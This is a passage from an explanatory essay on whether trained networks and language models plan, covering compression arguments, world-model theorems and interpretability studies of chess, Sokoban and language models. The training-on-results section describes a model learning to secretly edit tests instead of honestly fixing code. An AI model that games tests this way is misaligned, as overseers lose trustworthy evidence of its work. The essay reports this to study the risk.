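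This obstacle is smaller for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes input for the next, so the same layers can run thousands of times on a single problem. Hubinger and colleagues had expected that being able to save intermediate results would make it easier for a system to implement a complicated search.

Part of the dispute is about what "search" means. In a discussion of the essay, defenders of the compression argument said they meant any general method that takes a problem and returns a good solution. People solve problems this way while evaluating perhaps a few dozen candidates, mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. A network that did the same would be searching by the defenders' definition, but hardly at all by the essay's. The difference matters less than it seems for the question of optimal planning, because a general problem-solver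 that considers a few dozen candidates is a bounded planner under either definition.

The compression argument also gives little support to optimal planning in particular. An optimal planner would predict human text badly, although the simplest one may well be shorter to describe than a human-like planner, whose description has to include people's biases and limits. Suppose including these adds 1,000 bits to the description and improves predictions by only a millionth of a bit per token. Over a trillion tokens that saves a million bits, so a training process that found the shortest description of all its data would include them. Compression favours a general planner that can simulate many people with different goals and different amounts of patience.

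A further objection is that many kinds of mind could do well in training, so we shouldn't expect to get a human-like one. Its supporters usually have an AI system's values in mind, but the same reasoning could apply to how it plans. If a network could differ from people in 33 independent ways, with ten possibilities for each, there would be 10<sup>33</sup> combinations. This count shouldn't be treated as a probability, because the features may be strongly related and the training data will already have ruled out most combinations. Critics add that, before GPT-3 existed, similar counting would have suggested that text prediction could never produce a useful model, because more useless models than useful ones could get a good score. They suggest training many models separately and checking whether they behave alike on new problems, which would be much better evidence than counting.

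If the objection succeeds, a model could match people's writing closely while planning in a way that is neither human nor optimal, and the difference might show only in situations unlike its training data. The objection doesn't favour optimal planning, which is only one of many ways the model could plan.

### Training on results

The argument from human text breaks down once a model also receives outcome-based training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards it for results. Matching people's mistakes then no longer gives the best score. If policy π chooses answer a with probability π(a), and the answer earns reward R(a), training tries to increase

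Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a) × R(a)

Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. A model that copies the programmers in the earlier example writes the correct line 70 per cent of the time and scores 0.7 on average, while a model that always writes the correct line scores 1.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The best policy then follows the same formula as the chess forecasts that combined search with human habit, except that the reward replaces the search's estimate and the original model replaces the human network. A smaller λ again means a weaker penalty.

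Training on results can make a model routinely use a method that people almost never use. Suppose an honest repair to a program passes the test 60 per cent of the time, while secretly editing the test always succeeds. People almost never edit the test, so the original model does so once in 10,000 attempts. With λ at 0.2, the trained model edits the test less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.05 it does so 23 per cent of the time, and with λ at 0.02 over 99.99 per cent.

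Outcome-based training can reinforce a method only if the model tries it at least occasionally. In a million attempts, the original model would edit the test about 100 times, which gives training something to reward. A trick it used only once in a trillion attempts would almost certainly never come up. So human text still influences which options the model discovers, by making some more likely than others. Outcome-based training removes the reason to expect human-level limits, and it can keep rewarding better planning as tasks get harder. But a system trained this way has learned from the options it happened to try, whereas an optimal planner would compare every possible option.

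### Persistence on long tasks

Some AI theorists go further and argue that any system that can do long, difficult tasks will behave as if it wants something. They mean that it keeps steering towards some result whatever gets in its way, and they make no claim about feelings.

Their reason is that nobody can write down a full plan for a long task in advance. Suppose a biologist runs 20 experiments in sequence, each with three possible results. A plan that covered every possible series of results would have 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, branches. It is far easier to do one experiment, think about the result and then choose the next, because the biologist then plans only for results that occur. Someone who works this way has to return to the same goal after each surprise, or the project will drift. The theorists add that an AI system might pursue a goal other than the one its designers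 intended, just as people, whom evolution selected for having children, invented contraception.

Critics reply that a language model can already work around obstacles to achieve a result someone asks for, and will pursue a different result if the instructions change. The user therefore controls what it "wants", whereas the usual worries about AI concern goals that the user can't see or change. A system trained for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work might also aim only to do an hour's work that the person would approve of. Defenders answer that this still counts as wanting, and that whether people can see and control what a system wants is a separate question. Both sides expect the control to become less secure if most of a system's ability comes from reinforcement learning on results.

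The argument supports persistence, which doesn't require optimal planning. Someone who thinks of only two or three options after each setback, and takes the first that seems good enough, can keep going for months and complete a very long task. Better planning would help, especially where a mistake is hard to reverse, but the argument doesn't show how much better it has to be.

### What an agent with many goals must know

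*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence, a proof that capable agents need a good world model. The proof applies to an agent that can pursue many multi-step goals in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can observe the state fully and can get from any state to any other. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve in order. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of an optimal agent. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as an optimal one.

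In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two goals and sees which it pursues. Suppose the observer doesn't know that the office robot's coffee deliveries succeed 30 per cent of the time. The observer asks the robot either to press the red button and then succeed in at most k of its next 100 deliveries, or to press the blue button and then succeed in more than k. If k is 20, a good agent presses blue, because it will almost certainly succeed more than 20 times. If k is 40, it presses red. An optimal agent switches from blue to red at k = 30, so the observer can infer that the chance of success is about 30 per cent. By offering similar choices for every action in every state, the observer can reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's responses.

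An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong point. If p is the true probability, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.07. For an agent that does only a tenth as well as an optimal one (δ = 0.9), the error can be up to 0.2 at the same depth, but only 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a great deal about its world if it can pursue very long goals. But Richens and colleagues also prove that it may be impossible to recover anything about these probabilities from an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action.

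*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't observe fully. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original result required.

Requiring an agent to do well on every goal is still unrealistic. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any non-optimal agent that chooses its actions based only on its current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test one part of the environment at a time. Where an agent does well on the goals that depend on a particular action, its choices accurately reveal that action's effects, even if it does very badly on other goals. Richens and colleagues had found something similar in a simulated environment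 with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the world models recovered from them were still fairly accurate on average.

None of this shows that such agents plan, let alone that they plan optimally. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would pass the same test. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), which examines how much an optimal policy reveals about the world, also makes no claim about what form a world model takes inside an agent.

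The theorem also allows large gaps in the knowledge an optimal planner would need. Suppose an action has a one in 1,000 chance of producing some result. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is almost 0.005, nearly five times that probability, so the agent may know nothing about the possibility. Unusual plans often depend on such rare possibilities. For example, an agent could meet the theorem's standard without knowing which distant acquaintance might send 20 dollars to someone they barely remember.

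The proof also doesn't test whether an agent can think of unusual means, because the robot chooses between two buttons that are both named in the task. Players in the train-yard experiment seemed to struggle with thinking of the right action. The tenant can pursue thousands of everyday goals that take several steps, from cooking dinner to moving house, and so must know a good deal about how the world works. But on Monday evening, the tenant thought of only four ways to raise money for the rent.

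## Planning found inside trained networks

Researchers can look for planning inside a trained network as it runs, rather than inferring it from behaviour alone. What they should look for depends on what counts as planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a good test case because it can run in two ways. With tree search, it simulates games that might follow from each promising move and uses the results to choose. Without it, the network processes the board once and outputs a move.

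On a strict view, AlphaGo plans only when it uses tree search. A chess player who sees an obvious move can imagine how other moves would turn out, and may find a better one without learning anything new about chess. AlphaGo with tree search can do the same if it has more time. The network alone can't, because it gives the same answer to the same board no matter how much time passes. Planning also tends to take many steps in sequence, and a network with, for example, eight layers can perform very few.

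On a looser view, a system plans whenever something like a simulation of the future helps determine what it does. A network could in principle run such a simulation in a single pass through its layers. The simulation might not need to be long, since tree search gets much of its benefit from the first few positions it examines. Defenders of the strict view accept this possibility only for networks with very many layers.

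The argument that planners will seek resources needs only the looser kind of planning. A system that simulates outcomes can find that more money would serve its goal, even if no earlier system of its kind had acted on this. Planning in the strict sense raises a further concern, because a system that improves with more computing time can change its behaviour without new training.

The looser definition matches the earlier distinction between planning and habit, so it seems better for deciding whether a network plans at all. But improving with more time is a useful sign of how close a planner comes to the ideal, because an optimal planner uses every available resource, including time. It is one of four tests for something close to optimal planning:

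- More computation: the system chooses better when it has more time to think.
- Greater depth: it can plan further ahead than its training required.
- New goals: it can work out how to reach goals it was not trained to pursue.
- New means: it finds ways to reach a goal that nobody showed it.

People pass all four tests to some degree. For example, a tenant with an extra hour may think of a fifth way to raise 600 dollars. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence of optimal planning, though failing any of them is strong evidence against it.

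### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela, like AlphaZero, normally combines a network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network alone considers future moves or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position. The network has 15 layers and processes each board only once, yet it reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess.

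"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 chess puzzles that the network Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, and then gives checkmate with a rook. If Leela looks ahead, its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the board, should contain information about the rook move before the knight moves.

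Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers first replaced those for one square with activations from a slightly altered board. Doing this at the follow-up move's destination could reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Even the most important of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

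The same method revealed a component that often carries information from the follow-up move's destination to the first move's. Blocking this connection means setting one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less.

The researchers used their understanding of how this component works to design a probe, a small program that reads a particular fact from a network's activations. The probe identified the follow-up move correctly 92 per cent of the time. A probe of the same design, trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, was correct only 15 per cent of the time, so the original probe was not solving the puzzles itself.

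These results are good evidence that Leela uses information about its own future moves. They don't show how often it does so, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require it. In the AXRP interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner guessed that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that it matters less when simple rules settle the choice.

### Comparing moves and choosing between them

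Comparing several lines of play takes more than looking ahead along one. Jenner described an informal test on a few positions where either of two first moves led to checkmate. When the researchers interfered with one move, Leela still rated the position as winning, but when they interfered with both, it didn't. The network seemed to detect that either move was enough to win.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this more systematically with 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the follow-up to one move often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if it weighed both. Cruz also found traces of later moves, and a probe could read even the seventh, counting both players' turns, slightly better from Leela than from a random network. But Cruz could not rule out that all of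 this was sophisticated pattern matching.

Leela may find the best move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move appeared at a middle layer, but later layers replaced it with another. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles selected by the same rules. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on the solved and failed puzzles, so look-ahead had apparently worked in both.

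Most of the abandoned solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken this bias towards safe play, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. Leela also has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97 per cent of these puzzles that output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. Leela would therefore have done better by trying both moves and comparing its estimates, which is the simplest form of search.

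A stronger version of the network has similar lapses. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where a queen move gives immediate checkmate. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. The researchers traced the checkmate's lower probability to the network giving too much weight to defence. They also found that the network works on different candidate moves largely in parallel, whereas people seem to imagine future situations one at a time.

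An optimal planner would always play a checkmate it had found. Leela may not, because look-ahead is only one influence on its choice of move, and a general bias towards safe moves can outweigh it. The network behaves more like an experienced player with one second to move than like a planner that ranks its options.

### Learning the results of someone else's search

A network can also gain the benefits of search by learning from the results of searches. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a chess network that plays without tree search. The network is a transformer, the same general design as a language model, and it learned from positions that the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated by searching. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this method as distilling a search-based algorithm into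 a network. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), the network has 270 million parameters, learned to estimate values, and reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games.

We can't tell from this performance alone whether the network plans. It could have learned to look ahead, or learned very many patterns that usually agree with Stockfish. Jenner and colleagues consider look-ahead possible because the network resembles Leela's in design and strength. If it learned only patterns, the planning happened beforehand, and the network will be reliable only where those patterns hold.

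### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

The clearest account of planning inside a network comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto target squares. The character can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like the simple planning problems that Bylander studied.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network on 900,000 puzzles, each with four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid. They used outcome-based training, in which the network earned points for putting boxes on targets and for finishing, and lost a little for every step. They gave it no solutions to copy and no search program. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it keeps its activations from one move to the next.

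A probe could predict the direction of more than 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. Changing the activations that the probe read often changed what the network did, so the network was using this plan to choose its actions.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the network builds the plan. Many of its activations form maps of the grid, and each of these maps stands for one direction. A high value on the "right" map means that a box on that square should go right. The network fills in these maps as follows:

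1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. It extends the marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It continues in a straight line where it can and turns where it must.
3. At walls and other obstacles, it produces negative values. These spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, which lets another path develop.
4. If two paths disagree about which way a box should go next, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

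Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appear on the maps at first, but the one with slightly higher values suppresses the other within a couple of moves. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two routes compete, both stayed active.

The researchers also erased the network's memory in the 59 of its 96 maps that hold its paths, and the share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. Part of the difference is because there are more path maps, but erasing a random 37 of the path maps still caused a fall of 41.3 per cent.

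This is planning by the looser definition, and it involves some comparison between plans, but it is less clear that the network searches for the best plan. In 2024 the researchers looked for a value attached to each complete plan and found none, though they had low confidence in that negative result. The later work suggests that the network never compares the lengths of two paths. It resembles Simon's satisficer in that it tends to take the path that connects a box to a target first. That path is usually the shorter one, but the researchers could make the network take a longer one.

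Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that searches for plans to achieve an objective. The label is reasonable if competition between partial paths counts as search. But this doesn't show that training produces general planners, because the network's method works only on a grid with boxes.

### What extra thinking time does

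Researchers give the Sokoban network extra computing steps by showing it the same board several times before letting it move. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The benefit was larger on harder puzzles, but more than 16 steps made the results slightly worse. In puzzles that the network solved only with extra computing steps, running it without them led it to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes. The extra computation let it extend its plan far enough to avoid this.

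The network also learned to gain extra time for planning. Early in a puzzle, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers gave it six extra steps of computation before its first move, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking, and these versions replaced many of the circles with waiting.

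The network can plan in larger puzzles, but only after it has been modified. The original can't accept a bigger grid, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part that turns its plan into a move. The altered network solved 64 of 484 puzzles that were both wider and taller than those in its training. On long zigzag corridors, it succeeded on grids up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, however long it ran. The 2025 team then made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a 40 by 40 puzzle. Its plans had probably been fading before they reached the end of a long path.

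The table scores the game networks on the four tests. It includes Leela with tree search for comparison.

| System | More computation | Greater depth | New goals | New means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | no | not shown | no | new lines of legal moves |
| Leela with tree search | yes | yes | no | new lines of legal moves |
| DeepMind's chess transformer | no | not shown | no | new lines of legal moves |
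| Sokoban network | yes, up to a point | yes, after researchers altered it | new layouts only | new routes from four basic moves |

Leela passes the first two tests only with a search procedure that programmers wrote. Its network has 15 layers and can't add more when a position is difficult. In Sandmann and colleagues' tournament, removing the last three layers lowered the network's rating from 2268 to 1117.

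None of these networks can take on a different kind of goal. If Leela were given the goal of losing as slowly as possible, or the Sokoban network the goal of arranging the boxes in a square, we could not expect a sensible plan. The networks also show only a modest ability to find new means. They combine familiar moves in ways they haven't encountered before, as the tenant might combine selling a guitar with working two days for a removal firm. But the rules give them a short list of actions, so they never have to come up with an action themselves.

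### A rhyme chosen before the line

Language models have a much wider range of goals and actions, which makes planning inside them harder to identify. Most of the research concerns latent planning, which happens in a network's activations rather than in written words. Rhyming couplets are a popular test because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and a good line has to lead up to that word.

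The best-known result comes from a 2025 study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, its activations already contained representations of "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, it wrote a different line that ended with "habit".

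The model therefore had at least two endings available and wrote towards one of them. This is small-scale means-end reasoning, with the rhyme as the goal and the earlier words as the means. It is also clearly bounded, since two candidates is fewer than the tenant considered.

### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why a probe's success at reading a model's future words from its activations is not evidence of planning. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't need to plan, but a probe could predict many of its future numbers. A probe may also find information that the model never uses. Many earlier studies trained such probes, and some mistakenly treated success as evidence of planning.

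They propose two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a word or idea that:

1. causes the model to produce that word or idea later on
2. causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it

Suppose a model completes a sentence about the capital of Texas with "is Austin". It may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", which would meet the first condition. But the model would probably write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation does not affect that word and the second condition is not met.

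In the Sokoban network, too, a probe could predict behaviour from activations that did little to cause it. The probe predicted fairly well which way the character would walk, but changing the activations it read altered the move as intended in only 7 per cent of cases. Changing the activations read by a second probe, which predicted the direction of the boxes, had the intended effect in 49 per cent of cases, so those activations did much more to cause the behaviour.

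### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested their conditions on Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural completion is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an".

All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, also wrote it whenever "an" was correct. Accuracy on "an" rose with model size, and the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Smaller models often seemed to compute the answer without using it to choose the words before it. In a similar task that involved counting, they could produce phrases like "there are 1 dog".

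In the 14-billion-parameter model, a representation of "accountant" became active before the model wrote the article and strengthened another representation that favoured "an". Removing such representations made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on "a", probably because the models write "a" by default and need no plan for it.

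The models also choose between "is" and "are" by anticipating a number, as in "there is 1 dog left". Hanna and Ameisen use this case to answer the objection that "an accountant" is effectively one long word to the model, which would leave nothing to plan. Their answer is convincing, because that explanation is much less plausible for "is 1", but the plan still reaches only one word beyond the next.

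Rhyming couplets are a more demanding task, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the model's representation of the first line's rhyme sound and strengthened a different one. The second line then ended with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, so the first condition held.

To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the altered and the original lines, then had the model finish them while still pushing it towards the new sound. If the altered lines had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when finishing them. It was about equally likely to do so with either set of lines. The model seems to write most of the line with little influence from the rhyme, then draw on the first line as the end approaches.

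In a small minority of couplets, however, the larger models represented a specific word such as "night" early enough to write "in the night". This looks like planning for a short phrase.

### Information that a model stores but doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplet writing in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break between the two lines, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented its rhyme.

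The researchers then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. If the model used information stored at the line break, its second line should switch to the new rhyme. For comparison, they made the same replacement at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
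|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

All three models had the rhyme information at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used it. The other two took the rhyme from the original word whenever they needed it. Both are larger than Gemma, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Each figure comes from 100 completions of only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between 67 per cent and 2 per cent is too wide to be an accident of sampling.

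Even for Gemma-3-27B, the experiment shows only that the model meets Hanna and Ameisen's first condition, because Ma and Rui counted how often the ending changed but did not check whether the words before it led up to the new rhyme.

### Planning and improvising in the same model

A single model may plan on one occasion and not on another. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which also ended its line with "habit". But its representations of "habit" affected the output only when it was about to write that word. It improvised a rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku would have planned, and a reader could not have told from the poem which method it had used.

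The researchers then tested the model on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. Their method found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive on the rest. One of the planned solutions sorted a list of pairs by the second item. The model wrote a comma after the list's name because it already represented the instruction to sort by the second item, which would come next. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

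The model also made bad plans. An earlier version, not yet trained to follow instructions, had plans for two different formulas for the same problem and wrote the wrong one. Suppressing the wrong plan produced the right formula. An optimal planner would have compared the results of the two formulas, but this model seems to have followed whichever it represented more strongly, much as the Sokoban network does with competing paths.

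These experiments cover only part of the four tests. Language models accept new goals, since a user can ask for a poem or a program on almost any subject. The plans found inside them reach from one word to about a line ahead, and no one has shown that they extend beyond what training required. None of the experiments gave a model more time to think, which language models normally get by writing out their reasoning. The experiments also didn't test whether a model can find unusual means, because the tasks have ordinary solutions. The models studied are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so a failure to plan in them is little evidence that the newest systems would fail too.

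### Why training may produce so little planning

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the future word and also learn how to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. For example, choosing "an" before "accountant" uses different mechanisms from leading up to a rhyme. A model can usually improve its predictions more easily in other ways, and it learns to plan when those run out. This would explain why planning appears in one common task at a time, and not as the single general planner that the compression argument predicts.

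Training on existing text also protects a model from the results of poor planning. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", and the model continues from there. A model that learns from its own output has to continue from the "a" it wrote, and may lose its reward because of it. Outcome-based training could therefore favour planning ahead more strongly.

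The Sokoban network fits this suggestion, since it learned entirely from the results of its own moves and developed the most complete planning of any network described here. But it differs from language models in its design and its task, so its better planning may not be due to its training. Nainani and colleagues made a closer comparison, between two versions of the same language model. The version trained to follow instructions solved all 13 tasks for which it planned, and the earlier version solved seven. The earlier version often planned too but chose worse targets, so in this case the later training seems to have improved an ability the model already had.

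## Planning in what language models write and do

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives a model more computation and leaves a record that researchers can check for signs of search. For example, a model choosing a move in a game may write that if it plays in one place, the opponent will have to block in another. But the record can mislead, because a model may compute things it never writes down and write things that don't affect its choice.

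### Search trees in written reasoning

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned such records into search trees. The models played four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study people. It is less common online than chess, which appears so often in training text that models might recall good moves instead of working them out. Each pair of the 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404.

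The companies behind GPT-5, Claude and several other models release only summaries of their models' reasoning. The researchers therefore analysed 9,696 traces, one for each turn, from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree by listing every move the player had explicitly considered and attaching each reply to the move it answered. To check the results, a person transcribed 140 of the traces into trees by hand. GPT-5's trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6 per cent of these cases and matched exactly in 75 per cent, and most of the mismatches were small.

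Models that searched more tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, played at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, it built larger search trees and won more often. The weights were the same at both levels, so the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement.

The trees were shallow, with a maximum depth that averaged 1.78 moves across the language models, counting both players' moves, and 3.48 for the model that searched deepest. Researchers had fitted a search model to people's play and inferred a depth of 4 to 6 moves. The gap is hard to interpret because the language models' figure counts moves they wrote down, while the human figure comes from a fitted model that probably overstates conscious planning. A fairer comparison would have people think aloud, or fit the same search model to the language models' moves.

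The number of first moves a model considered (its search breadth) predicted how often it won. Once Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth, search depth did not improve the prediction. The study can't rule out a modest benefit from depth, because it covered only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search deeper. These results contrast only partly with the human ones. Practice made people search deeper, but it also made them overlook fewer patterns, which improved their play at least as much.

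### Whether the deeper moves affect the choice

A model could write down five moves of look-ahead and then choose as if it had looked only one move ahead. To find out whether this happens, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for turning a search tree into a choice. All the rules start from the same value estimate h(s), which counts the player's useful patterns in position s, as van Opheusden and colleagues' model did, and subtracts the opponent's. After one of the player's candidate moves, when the opponent is about to reply, the value of the position is

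V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × min<sub>s′</sub> V(s′)

Here s′ stands for the positions that follow the replies in the tree, and taking the "min" means assuming that the opponent will choose the reply worst for the player. The number γ sets how much the deeper moves count. With γ at 1, only the ends of the branches matter (the "full-tree" model), and with γ at 0, only the position straight after the candidate move matters (the "myopic" model). Each candidate's probability is then proportional to e<sup>V</sup>.

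Suppose a player is choosing between an attack and a quiet move. The attack leads to a position worth 2, but the player has noticed a reply that would reduce this to −1. The quiet move is worth 1 whatever the opponent does. The probability of the attack is 73 per cent under the myopic model, 12 per cent under the full-tree model, and 38 per cent when γ is 0.5.

The myopic model predicted moves better than the tree-search model for all 13 language models that had produced enough data. On 1,748 turns, only one of the two predicted the move correctly, and on 1,236 of those it was the myopic model. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every language model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a tree-search model predicted human players' moves better than a myopic one.

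Still, predictions restricted to the moves in the tree were more accurate than predictions that allowed any legal move. The improvement was largest for language models that considered few moves, since knowing those moves helped greatly in predicting the one they played. Their decisions, like that of the tenant with four ways to raise 600 dollars, depended largely on which options came up at all.

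The value estimate came from research on people and might have suited shallow search better than deep search, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of 15 features. The myopic model again did better for all 13 language models, but the best γ was zero for only ten of them. It was 0.21 and 0.23 for two others and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at its medium setting, so these three may have given the deeper moves some weight.

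"Myopic" also overstates how short-sighted the models were. Their value estimate includes the opponent's threats, so a position where the opponent has three in a line gets a low value without an extra step of search. Models that gave those threats more weight won more often.

In a second test, the researchers edited the reasoning of three of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and how far ahead it looked. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs and had the model that had written the reasoning choose a move straight away from the shortened version. The table shows how often the new move differed from the original.

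| What the researchers removed | Moves changed in the three models |
|---|---|
| The final decision | between 0.0% and 2.1% |
| The final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and all discussion of the rejected move with the largest branch | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The final decision and any look-ahead beyond the chosen move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

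Also restoring the deeper look-ahead lowered the last set of figures by at most 2.1 percentage points. The discussion of the chosen move therefore affects the choice, and the paragraphs that cover only the move itself, and not what follows it, are nearly enough to produce that choice.

This experiment shows that a model doesn't need to reread its deeper analysis, but that analysis may still have influenced the verdict when the model first wrote it. A verdict such as "so the centre looks best" mentions only the first move, so it would stay in the shortened reasoning even if it came from a much deeper analysis. To test for this influence, researchers would have to delete the deeper paragraphs and let the model write the rest of its reasoning again without them. The comparison of choice rules is better evidence, because a verdict based on deep analysis should have made the full-tree model fit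 better.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the short-sightedness. A network may be bad at carrying a value from the end of a branch back to its start when the two are far apart in the text. It may respond to obvious threats instead of comparing final positions. Or it may have learned to give little weight to its own forecasts, which would be sensible if they are poor. A player who correctly imagines each successive position 80 per cent of the time will get the fourth one right only 41 per cent of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>).

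All of this evidence comes from one game and from models that are now well behind the best. Qwen3-Max was the only proprietary model whose full reasoning could be studied. A language model might also look ahead in its activations without writing anything down, as Leela's network does, and a search tree built from its text would miss this.

### A plan that changes as the model writes

Experiments that look for latent planning in language models tend to find plans that reach only a short way ahead. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer a Bayesian explanation. They start from the idea that predicting the next token x already involves anticipating whole continuations s of the prompt I:

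P(x | I) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(x | s) × P(s | I)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each continuation depends on how well it fits the prompt and on how common it is in general:

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s)

Yan and colleagues propose that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to a model, because the model writes differently from people. Many continuations then seem to fit the prompt about equally well, so the general habit P(s) mostly determines what the model writes. As the model adds its own words, the context becomes more familiar, and the fit to the prompt matters more.

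Suppose a habitual answer has a prior probability of 80 per cent and a more apt one has 20 per cent. If the apt answer seems to fit the prompt twice as well as the habitual one, its probability rises to only 33 per cent, and the model starts with the habitual answer. If the apt answer later seems to fit 20 times as well, its probability is 83 per cent, and the plan changes partway through.

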